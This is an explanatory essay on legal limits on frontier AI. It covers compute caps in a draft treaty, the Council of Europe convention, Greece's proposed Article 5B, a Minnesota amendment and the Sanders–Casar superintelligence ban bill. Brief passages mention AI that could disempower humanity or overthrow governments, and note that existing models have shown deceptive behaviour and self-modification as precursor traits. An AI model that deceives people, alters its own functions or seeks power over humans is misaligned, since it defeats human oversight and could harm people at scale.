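# Legal limits on frontier AI: constitutions, treaties and non-binding declarations

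## What would be limited, and the legal forms a limit can take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want legal limits on it, but they disagree about what to limit and whether the limit belongs in a constitution, a statute or a treaty. Most of what governments have agreed on so far is not legally binding, and the leading powers treat the technology as a source of national strength.

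A single general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract. Developers produce this behaviour by training the model rather than programming it line by line. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. It starts with pre-training on very large datasets, and post-training then adapts the result. Both stages need specialised chips, and a frontier developer uses thousands of them. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. "Compute" is the usual word for both this work and the chips that do it.

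A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may be ordinary today, so a law that banned "frontier AI" without defining it would give a judge no clear standard to apply. Drafters have to define the limit in more specific terms.

### What a limit could cover

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to express as a number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty around such numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, and want a worldwide halt. Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP.

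Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so they set a low threshold. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much compute as their ban would allow. Others would set the threshold far higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that give thresholds would start a ban at anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Two of the four would prohibit a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the other two would allow it with a licence or under monitoring.

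A cap on training usually comes with a cap on hardware, because total compute is speed multiplied by time. Scher and colleagues would allow no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a secret run of that size on a single small cluster impractical. But it would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the hardware rule helps enforce the ban much more than the duty to seek approval.

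Numerical caps also weaken over time, because developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into training methods, and would allow runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list.

A limit could instead name a capability. On the way to superintelligence, Scher and colleagues worry most about automated AI research, where AI systems improve AI systems. They think this could set off a feedback loop that produces AI far beyond human level within months or a few years. A capability limit directly targets what people fear, while a FLOP count is only a proxy for it. But somebody has to test for the capability, which they can't do until a developer has trained at least part of the model. The treaty draft therefore combines the two kinds of limit. The size cap applies in advance, and the agreement's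 technical body can order a pause if monitoring of a permitted run reveals worrying abilities.

Deployment comes later in a model's life, when its developer makes it available for use. The only AI treaty open for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), concentrates on this stage. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention covers public and private uses of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could cause such interference. A rule of this type would largely not cover a company that trained a very powerful model and kept it in-house to speed up its own research.

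A limit could also apply to military use, which the convention does not cover because Article 3 excludes national defence from its scope. The same article frees each party from applying the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Some older treaties restrict a military use and little else. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, forbids states to employ or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it does not try to stop every test. Military use is harder to separate from civilian use with a general-purpose model, since the same product can serve both. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) mentions an incident in which Yemeni soldiers used Claude, a commercial model, to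 help design missile-guidance software. Claude's developer, the American company Anthropic, banned the accounts.

Finally, a law could forbid superintelligence itself, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general.) In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Such a ban is hard to apply directly. The treaty draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector can test for that. Under the rule Scher and colleagues propose, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice,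 their ban on superintelligence is a ban on large training runs and certain research.

### The legal forms

Any of these limits could take one of five forms. A company pledge is a developer's promise about its own conduct. In a non-binding declaration, governments state an intention without creating an obligation under international law. A statute is an ordinary law that a legislature passes. A treaty is an agreement between states, binding under international law. A constitutional limit is a rule in a state's constitution that restricts what the state or private parties may do with AI.

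| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A company, alone or with others | Nobody in law, as a rule; the company holds itself to it | No public authority, unless a statute or contract gives the promise legal force | The company rewrites or drops it |
| Non-binding declaration | Governments, often at a summit | Nobody in law; the governments that accept it have a political commitment | No court; other governments and the public can protest | A government stops acting on it |
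| Statute | A legislature | People and companies in its jurisdiction, and public bodies where the text covers them | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | A later majority repeals or amends it |
| Treaty | States that negotiate and ratify it | The states that ratify; companies usually only through each state's own law | Other parties, and an international body or court if the states have accepted one | A party withdraws under the treaty's terms, or the parties agree to end it |
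| Constitutional clause | Whoever holds the power to amend the constitution | The state, and private parties where the text or the courts extend it to them | Courts, in countries where they can overturn laws | A further amendment, by the same difficult procedure |

AI companies also use the word "constitution" for documents that guide their models' behaviour, such as the 84-page text that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Unlike a legal constitution, these documents do not restrict any government. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, says Anthropic has been open that its text is not a constitution in the law-school sense.

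A declaration can look like a treaty, and its title does not determine whether it is one. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A text is legally binding only if the states intended it to create legal obligations. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, distinguished such agreements from texts that states intended to be "binding solely at the political level". A vaguely worded text can still be legally binding. Even a duty only to consult or negotiate is a legal duty if the states intended it as one, and a third party may judge, within limits, whether they carried it out in good faith.

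States sometimes deliberately leave it unclear whether they intend an agreement to be binding. *The twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements* recounts how lawyers drew opposite conclusions about whether the Allied leaders meant to bind their countries at Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam during the Second World War. The question is still debated, and a special rapporteur of the United Nations' International Law Commission has proposed draft conclusions on how to tell binding agreements from non-binding ones.

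A state normally signs a treaty first and consents to be bound by it only when it later ratifies. The Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, had 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still listed only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

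Even in force, a treaty like this reaches companies only indirectly. Each party must adopt or maintain laws or other measures that put the convention into effect, but has some choice about how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a regulation that works much like a statute across the member states, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A party may change its declaration at any time.

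A constitution is the highest law in a country's own legal system. A commentator in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes constitutions as a way to structure power, constrain authority and protect citizens, not as technology roadmaps. They are usually entrenched, meaning they are harder to change than ordinary statutes, for example because an amendment needs a supermajority. The Greek government has proposed a constitutional clause on AI, and a revision there requires votes in two successive parliaments, as the Associated Press reported in *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026).

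Entrenchment suits a principle, which can stand for decades, better than a figure such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure will probably need to change because the capability it stands for keeps changing, and Scher and colleagues expect to revise theirs. Their draft lets the head of the technical body alter a threshold immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Fixing the number in a constitution would prevent such changes.

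The five forms have no simple ranking from weak to strong. A constitutional clause may be the hardest to remove, but it binds only one country and gives a rival government no right to complain if that country ignores it. A treaty gives other states that right, but a party may find it easier to leave the treaty than to amend its own constitution.

### Binding force and effect

Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from whether it changes anyone's behaviour. A speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour on a village street would bind every driver without slowing anyone down. People in a queue mostly keep their places even though no law requires it.

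A list of who had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at some point would have been a poor guide to whether North Korea or Taiwan would acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty, left it and acquired them. Taiwan is not a party, yet Scher and colleagues note that it has repeatedly declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors to its nuclear facilities. However, the treaty's obligations failed to stop North Korea partly because the country withdrew from them, and Taiwan's inspections have a legal basis outside the NPT, in a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

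Compliance can also be misleading, because if a treaty requires only what its parties already do, they will all comply without changing anything. The Framework Convention could bind dozens of states and have no effect on military AI, since it does not cover defence. To show that a rule had an effect, one has to show that a state would have acted differently without it.

Binding force still has value. A state that breaks a legal obligation is legally answerable to other states, and an arbitrator or court may be able to rule on the breach if the states have accepted its authority. This can give a state more to lose from a breach, which helps create a credible commitment, a promise others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for the one who made it. There is dispute over how much legal form adds to what a state would lose when the limit covers a technology governments badly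 want.

### Where the four views part

Supporters of constitutional limits want the rules entrenched so that a government cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. Sceptics reply that states will not bind themselves on strategic AI, meaning frontier AI that a government values for the military, intelligence or economic advantage it gives over rivals. Some see non-binding declarations as a useful first step, because governments will sign them now and may build on them later. Others think only a binding treaty with inspection would work, because each state has to worry about defection, in which another state breaks the agreed limit, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage.

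Much of this disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether constitutional limits hold when a government says that national security requires an exception. If courts and parliaments tend to give way, entrenchment is weakest in the cases where frontier AI matters most to the state. The second is whether declarations on AI have changed what states do, since the argument for starting with them depends on at least some governments having acted differently after signing. The third is whether anyone could detect a breach, which depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. A state that expects its rivals to cheat undetected has little reason to accept a ban on large training runs, even a legally binding one.

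## The case for writing AI limits into constitutions

A government that fears its rivals would cheat on a treaty can still limit itself at home. Some people want that limit written into the constitution, so that the next government can't easily remove it. They draw on older arguments for putting part of a country's law beyond the reach of an ordinary majority.

### Tying one's own hands

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-restraint on the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. Elster called this precommitment, in which someone who expects to choose badly later removes the option now.

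The argument for constitutional limits on AI starts with a parliament that believes nobody should build a system people can't control. It may expect a later parliament to think differently under pressure, such as after an attack or in a recession when the one growing industry wants a rule lifted. That later parliament could easily repeal an ordinary statute. If repeal needs a supermajority, or a second vote after an election, a short panic will usually pass before the procedure ends, while a lasting change of opinion can still change the law. Company pledges lack this protection. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but each company judges for itself whether that has happened.

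Elster later doubted his own analogy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that constitution-makers often bind others rather than themselves, because the faction in power writes its preferences into a text that its opponents will struggle to change. The usual remedy is to require a supermajority, since a clause that needs opposition votes is less likely to reflect only one party's programme.

Timing is a harder problem for AI. Ulysses gave his orders before he could hear the Sirens, but the United States, whose companies train many of the leading frontier models, already has a huge AI industry. Its president told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, although he was using the word for AI in general. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of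 both houses of Congress and then approval by 38 of the 50 states. Greece can bind itself more easily, but it has no frontier developer to restrain.

### Promises that outsiders can believe

Entrenchment may also persuade people outside the government that it will keep its commitments. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked why lenders trusted the English government so much more after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it late or on their own terms, and nobody could stop them. After 1688 the Crown depended on Parliament for its taxes, and wealthy potential lenders had a voice there. Within about ten years the government's debt had grown more than tenfold. North and Weingast argued that the Crown could borrow more because it had lost much of its power to cheat its lenders.

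Historians dispute how much the constitution contributed. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of war. If they are right, a new constitutional limit may need a long record of compliance before outsiders trust it, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months.

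James Fearon, a political scientist, described in 1997 two ways a leader can convince a foreign rival that a threat or promise is serious. Sinking costs means spending resources immediately, for example by moving troops. Tying hands means ensuring that backing down later would hurt the leader, as when she makes a public promise that voters will punish her for breaking. A constitutional limit on AI mostly ties hands. It places little burden on the government until the government wants to break the rule, when it faces lawsuits and the charge of violating the country's highest law. Another state could reasonably trust such a clause more than a minister's speech. A company might also hesitate to build a data centre for training runs that will probably stay illegal for a decade.

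A constitutional limit on AI depends on somebody who can punish a breach. England's lenders had allies in Parliament, but a foreign government has to rely on its rival's judges, voters and opposition parties. That government may also race ahead whatever its rival's constitution contains.

### Concentrated power and access to courts

Constitutions exist largely to restrain people who govern, and AI may give those people more power. Governments have needed large numbers of officials to carry out orders, and officials can delay or refuse. If software takes over their work, that informal check weakens, and a constitutional limit on AI could provide a formal check in its place.

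Legal scholars Mei and Broyde (2025) of Emory University argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that this shift has already begun. They point to systems that allocate welfare benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk, and call such decisions acts of rule. In their view, anyone who rules through software needs authority from the people it affects, granted through representative institutions. They also want individuals to be able to refuse a system that intrudes on their conscience or credibly threatens to.

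Mei and Broyde's argument only partly supports a new constitutional clause. They want courts to apply principles that American law already contains, such as limits on how far Congress may delegate its power. They also focus on AI that performs public functions, but private companies build most frontier models. A clause that restrained only officials would not restrict what those companies train.

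Constitutional limits can also be harder for a government to ignore. A government department often enforces a statute, and a minister who dislikes the statute can choose not to act. If the constitution gives citizens an enforceable right, they can go to court without the government's permission.

Even a vague constitutional clause can become enforceable. In 1994 Germany added Article 20a to its constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations. In 2021, after young people and others filed complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the legislature to set out how greenhouse gas emissions would fall after 2030. The judges relied on the complainants' basic freedoms as well as on Article 20a, and they could measure the law against a temperature target that the legislature had adopted and a scientific estimate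 of the remaining carbon budget. Courts have no comparable agreed measure of how much more AI risk is acceptable.

### Rigidity and later generations

Constitutional rules are hard to change, so mistakes in them are hard to correct. Article 110 of the Greek constitution bars a new revision until five years after the previous one, so a badly drafted AI clause would stay in place for at least that long. When the Greek parliament last voted on the subject, ChatGPT had existed for less than four years.

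The vocabulary may change even faster than the technology. If the US constitution had already banned superintelligence when the Trump administration began using the word for all AI, lawyers could have argued that the ban covered ordinary software such as spam filters. A court would probably look to what the word meant when the ban was adopted, but the ban's scope would be uncertain until the court ruled.

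Leaving the details to statute, as constitutions do with taxation and policing, would avoid much of this but shift power to whoever writes the statute. If Parliament can define the covered systems by simple majority, it can adopt a definition that covers none.

Another objection is that later generations would have to live under an AI clause they had no vote on, even though they might know far more than its drafters about which systems were dangerous. Thomas Jefferson made the general argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison, in which he wrote that the earth belongs to the living and calculated that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

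Supporters have a good answer where the harm is irreversible. Later generations can repeal a mistaken ban, even if it takes two parliaments and several years, but they can't undo the damage if an uncontrolled system kills large numbers of people or permanently takes power from governments. Delay, however, can also do irreversible harm. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of an American bill to ban superintelligence, expects AI to bring "medical breakthroughs", and a later repeal would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment. The supporters' answer therefore supports a narrow limit on the worst outcomes much better than a broad limit on AI. A clause could also expire every 20 or 30 years unless a new parliament adopted it again.

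### Greece and Minnesota

The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented his government's proposal in May 2026. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he spoke of worldwide concern about what AI could do to democratic government and humanity. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, described the changes as a long-term safeguard on how people use AI. The Greek state is an enthusiastic user of the technology, and has modernised its border surveillance and rebuilt its tax administration since the financial crisis.

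The proposed Article 5B is a single sentence requiring AI to serve "the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so as to reduce AI's risks and make use of its advantages. Members of parliament voted for the article by 161 to 94 on 27 July, with 39 voting "present". On 16 September they voted for it by 161 to 95, with 37 voting "present", according to the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). No article in the package reached 180 votes in the 300-seat parliament.

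The shortfall makes the next stage harder. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, a proposal that wins at least 180 votes in one parliament needs only 151 in the next, but one that wins more than 150 and fewer than 180 then needs a three-fifths majority, or 180 votes. Greeks are due to elect the next parliament in spring 2027. That parliament will write the final provisions, so the wording of Article 5B could still change.

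Those 180 votes are within reach. According to Skai.gr, a "present" vote in this procedure means that a member declines to take a position for now, and it does not count as opposition. If everyone who voted "present" in September had voted yes, the article would have had 198 votes. But many of those members may lose their seats, and relations between the parties are poor. Ta Nea's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that on the day of the first vote Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, accused Mitsotakis of "institutional deviation".

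Members appear to have voted along party lines on the whole package of amendments, so these figures are poor evidence of their views on AI. The AI article was one of 33, by the count of the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, and others dealt with private universities and the president's term of office. In September the articles on universities, property and press freedom received almost identical counts, with 160 or 161 votes in favour and 95 against.

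In Minnesota, by contrast, a bipartisan group of lawmakers wanted voters to decide in November 2026 whether the state constitution should declare that AI "does not have the right to free speech". Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, describes the bill, SF 4114, as part of a package that would also keep under-18s off chatbots. The amendment would remove a defence that companies might raise against other laws, but it would not itself stop anyone building or using a model.

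Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, pointed to Character.AI, which was sued after the suicide of a Florida teenager who had used its chatbot. The company claimed that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's speech, but a federal court ruled against that claim, and the parties later settled. Critics replied that the amendment could affect people as well as software. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called AI a tool whose users and developers keep their rights. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that state constitutions usually add to citizens' liberties, while this amendment would reduce them.

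Even if voters approved it, the amendment would have a limited effect. A state constitution can't override the federal one, so a company could still raise a First Amendment defence. Bomboy's account ends in mid-April 2026, when the bill was with the state senate's Judiciary and Public Safety Committee. The bill needed a majority in both chambers of the legislature to reach the ballot, and it is unclear whether it got any further.

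### The statutory alternative

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar chose an ordinary bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit developing or deploying any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban would also cover AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

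The sponsors narrowed this definition within three weeks. Earlier in September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That wording might have covered models already on sale. But the new wording still gives courts no test for what counts as "most domains".

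For that reason the bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These are easier to test for. But a ban on deception could apply broadly, because researchers have already observed deceptive behaviour in existing models.

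A separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, or deploy unreleased ones. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would end the pause once it was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, and its secretary would adjust the threshold every year. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

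The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on appointments and money. A president who opposed the pause could quickly adopt weak rules and declare the department complete. If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause could last for years.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation, and the government could seize related assets and intellectual property, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously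 but wanted "a more measured approach".

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that both versions were still in committee. They will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a new bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. His Executive Order 14409 already rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

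Unlike Article 5B, the bill has definitions, a threshold, an enforcement agency and penalties, but it lacks durability. If Congress passed it in 2027, a different majority and a willing president could repeal it in 2029 without needing a supermajority or having to wait for an intervening election.

### Six questions for a constitutional clause

The effect of a proposed AI clause depends partly on whom it binds, what act it forbids, at what threshold the ban applies, who may sue, what a court may order, and whether defence is exempt.

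The Greek sentence answers hardly any of these questions. Its subject is artificial intelligence, which can't be sued, so a judge would have to decide whether the duty falls on ministers, companies or both. A claimant could argue for both, because Article 25 of the constitution already extends rights to relations between private parties where appropriate. The sentence names no forbidden act and no threshold. Greek courts must refuse to apply an unconstitutional law, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, can annul official decisions, but a claimant would first have to show that Article 5B created an enforceable right. The sentence also doesn't mention defence, whereas the neighbouring Article 5A, on access to information, expressly allows limits for national security. A lawyer could argue that this omission means there is no defence exemption, or that nobody would give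 up military AI without mentioning it.

Someone who wanted a definite answer to each question might write:

> No public authority or private person may train or run in Greece an AI system above the threshold that Parliament sets by law, unless an independent authority has licensed it. Parliament may lower the threshold with the votes of an absolute majority of its members and raise it with the votes of three-fifths. Any resident may bring a breach before the Council of State without showing personal harm. The court may suspend a training run, disconnect a system or order an official to act. This article applies to the armed forces and intelligence services, but the court may hear their cases in private.

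| Question | Proposed Article 5B | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Unclear | Public authorities, companies and individuals |
| What act does it forbid? | None | Training or running a covered system without a licence |
| At what threshold? | None | A level set by statute |
| Who may sue? | Unclear; general rules apply | Any resident |
| What may a court order? | Unclear; general rules apply | Suspension, disconnection or official action |
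| Is defence exempt? | Unclear | No |

One difficulty with the new clause is that it covers only models trained or run in Greece. A company could avoid it by training and running its model in another country and letting Greeks use it over the internet. Extending the clause to foreign services would close that gap, but it might also cut Greek hospitals and ministries off from models that the rest of Europe uses. If the EU's AI Act allowed a company to sell such a model across the Union, the company would probably challenge the Greek licence under EU law.

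The voting rule for the threshold is worse. It lets 151 members tighten the limit but requires 180 to relax it. This is meant to stop a government from loosening the rule under pressure, and it suits a technology in which the same compute produces more capable models each year. But a government with 151 seats could lower the threshold until it covered most useful AI and then lose the next election, and a successor with 151 seats would be 29 votes short of undoing the change. This is exactly Elster's worry about factions that bind other people. Requiring three-fifths in both directions would prevent this, but it would also let 121 members block a tightening that everyone else thought urgent.

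Open access to the courts also has drawbacks. A company could find a resident willing to sue its competitor and ask for a suspension during the case. Judges would need to understand capability tests that experts still argue about. The licensing authority would be independent only if the government couldn't pack it with supporters, which would also require a rule on appointments.

Covering defence causes the most political trouble. Private hearings protect military secrets, but they may leave a claimant arguing about evidence she can't see. Ministers would press for an exemption, much as governments have sought leeway under constitutional limits in Japan and Palau. A clause that could halt a defence ministry project would also need the support of 180 members, when a sentence that forbids nothing attracted 161.

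### When the constitution is the obstacle

In the United States, companies could use the existing constitution to challenge limits on AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks for two policies: requiring government approval before a company trains or releases a model, and classifying dangerous research so that nobody could publish it freely.

The First Amendment bars Congress from making laws "abridging the freedom of speech", which raises the question of what in an AI system counts as speech. In the leading case, Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a government licence to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his program was protected expression. The appeals court declined to extend the same protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The case ended without a Supreme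 Court ruling, so the question remains open.

Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected as speech, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. A model's weights (its parameters) probably are not, since people don't use trillions of numbers to exchange ideas. Critics could answer that a language model's working parts can't be separated from the expression they produce. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but doubt that a model will soon have speech rights of its own. If they are right, the Minnesota amendment would deny AI a right that courts are unlikely to grant.

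This gives drafters a reason to prefer limits on physical inputs. Mark and Scher say the First Amendment does not cover hardware at all, so a cap on chips or computing operations should be easier to defend than a rule about what a model may tell its users.

Licensing also raises the problem of prior restraint. American courts are more hostile to laws that stop speech before publication than to laws that punish it afterwards, but they tolerate some permit systems with strong procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Mark and Scher think a system for approving AI models could be upheld on similar terms. The charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill might therefore survive. The pause before it looks harder to defend, because a developer would have no licence to apply for and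 the government would have no deadline for deciding.

Classifying research would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher expect that the government would have to prove a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The closest model is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 a federal judge used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. Prosecutions under the Act are also rare, partly because a public trial can expose more secrets. In 2008, for example, prosecutors charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage rather than under the Act, although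 the roughly 150 documents he had shared with an Israeli contact included restricted nuclear data.

Secrecy can work even when most of the underlying science is public. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made faulty measurements, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A court would rarely see such a clear case for withholding an AI paper. A paper describing how to make training 10% more efficient poses no immediate threat, though 20 such papers together might enable a much smaller developer to build a dangerous model.

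In administrative law, the major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that neither policy can rest on existing powers. A new statute would solve this, but the agency's rulemaking may still take longer than developing a new model. A company that held a licence could also claim a right to notice and a hearing before losing it. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a licence entitles a developer to do and when that entitlement begins.

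Congress can grant an agency clearer powers, but it can't override the First Amendment by statute. If the Supreme Court held that training or releasing a model was protected speech, supporters of strict limits might need a federal amendment to reverse that ruling. That amendment would weaken a constitutional limit on government power so that the government could restrict AI.

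## The case that states will not bind themselves on a strategic technology

Sceptics expect any country that treats AI as strategic to reject limits on frontier AI, even limits that would survive every constitutional challenge, because its government fears its rivals more than it fears the technology. They think the United States and China will sign texts that involve no sacrifice, but none that would slow their own developers.

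The argument starts from the absence of a world government. If a builder breaks a contract, the customer can sue, and a court can seize the builder's property. No court can do the same to the United States or China. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common authority rather than disorder. Kenneth Waltz, who set out the modern version of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), concluded that states in anarchy have to rely on themselves for security.

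A government that halts large training runs can't assume that its rival will halt them too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that makes this point about China. According to the commentary, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced more than $53 billion in investments and a plan to reach superintelligence, and the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it paused alone.

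States have often caught up after falling behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Sceptics fear that a state that falls behind in AI may not be able to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. If AI systems also speed up AI research, a small lead could grow before rivals could close it.

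### What the two governments have said and done

American officials openly reject international limits on AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told other governments in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He described his administration's AI plan as a strategy for winning the race and advised against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

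Most of Kratsios's reasons had little to do with China, so a Chinese promise of restraint would not answer them. He argued that a focus on safety protects large incumbents and holds back poorer countries, and that centralised control makes tyranny more likely. He also compared AI with nuclear power, whose potential he thought the world had left unrealised for decades. His government nevertheless joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's non-binding declaration, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

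Trump repeated the position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, chaired by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using "SI" for "superintelligence" in his administration's broad sense. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* presents the speech partly as a warning.

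China's government has rejected one proposal to slow AI development, but its statements do not show how it would respond to others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered a question about the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The official account, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), quotes Guo supporting "open and inclusive development" but includes no comment from him on a slowdown itself.

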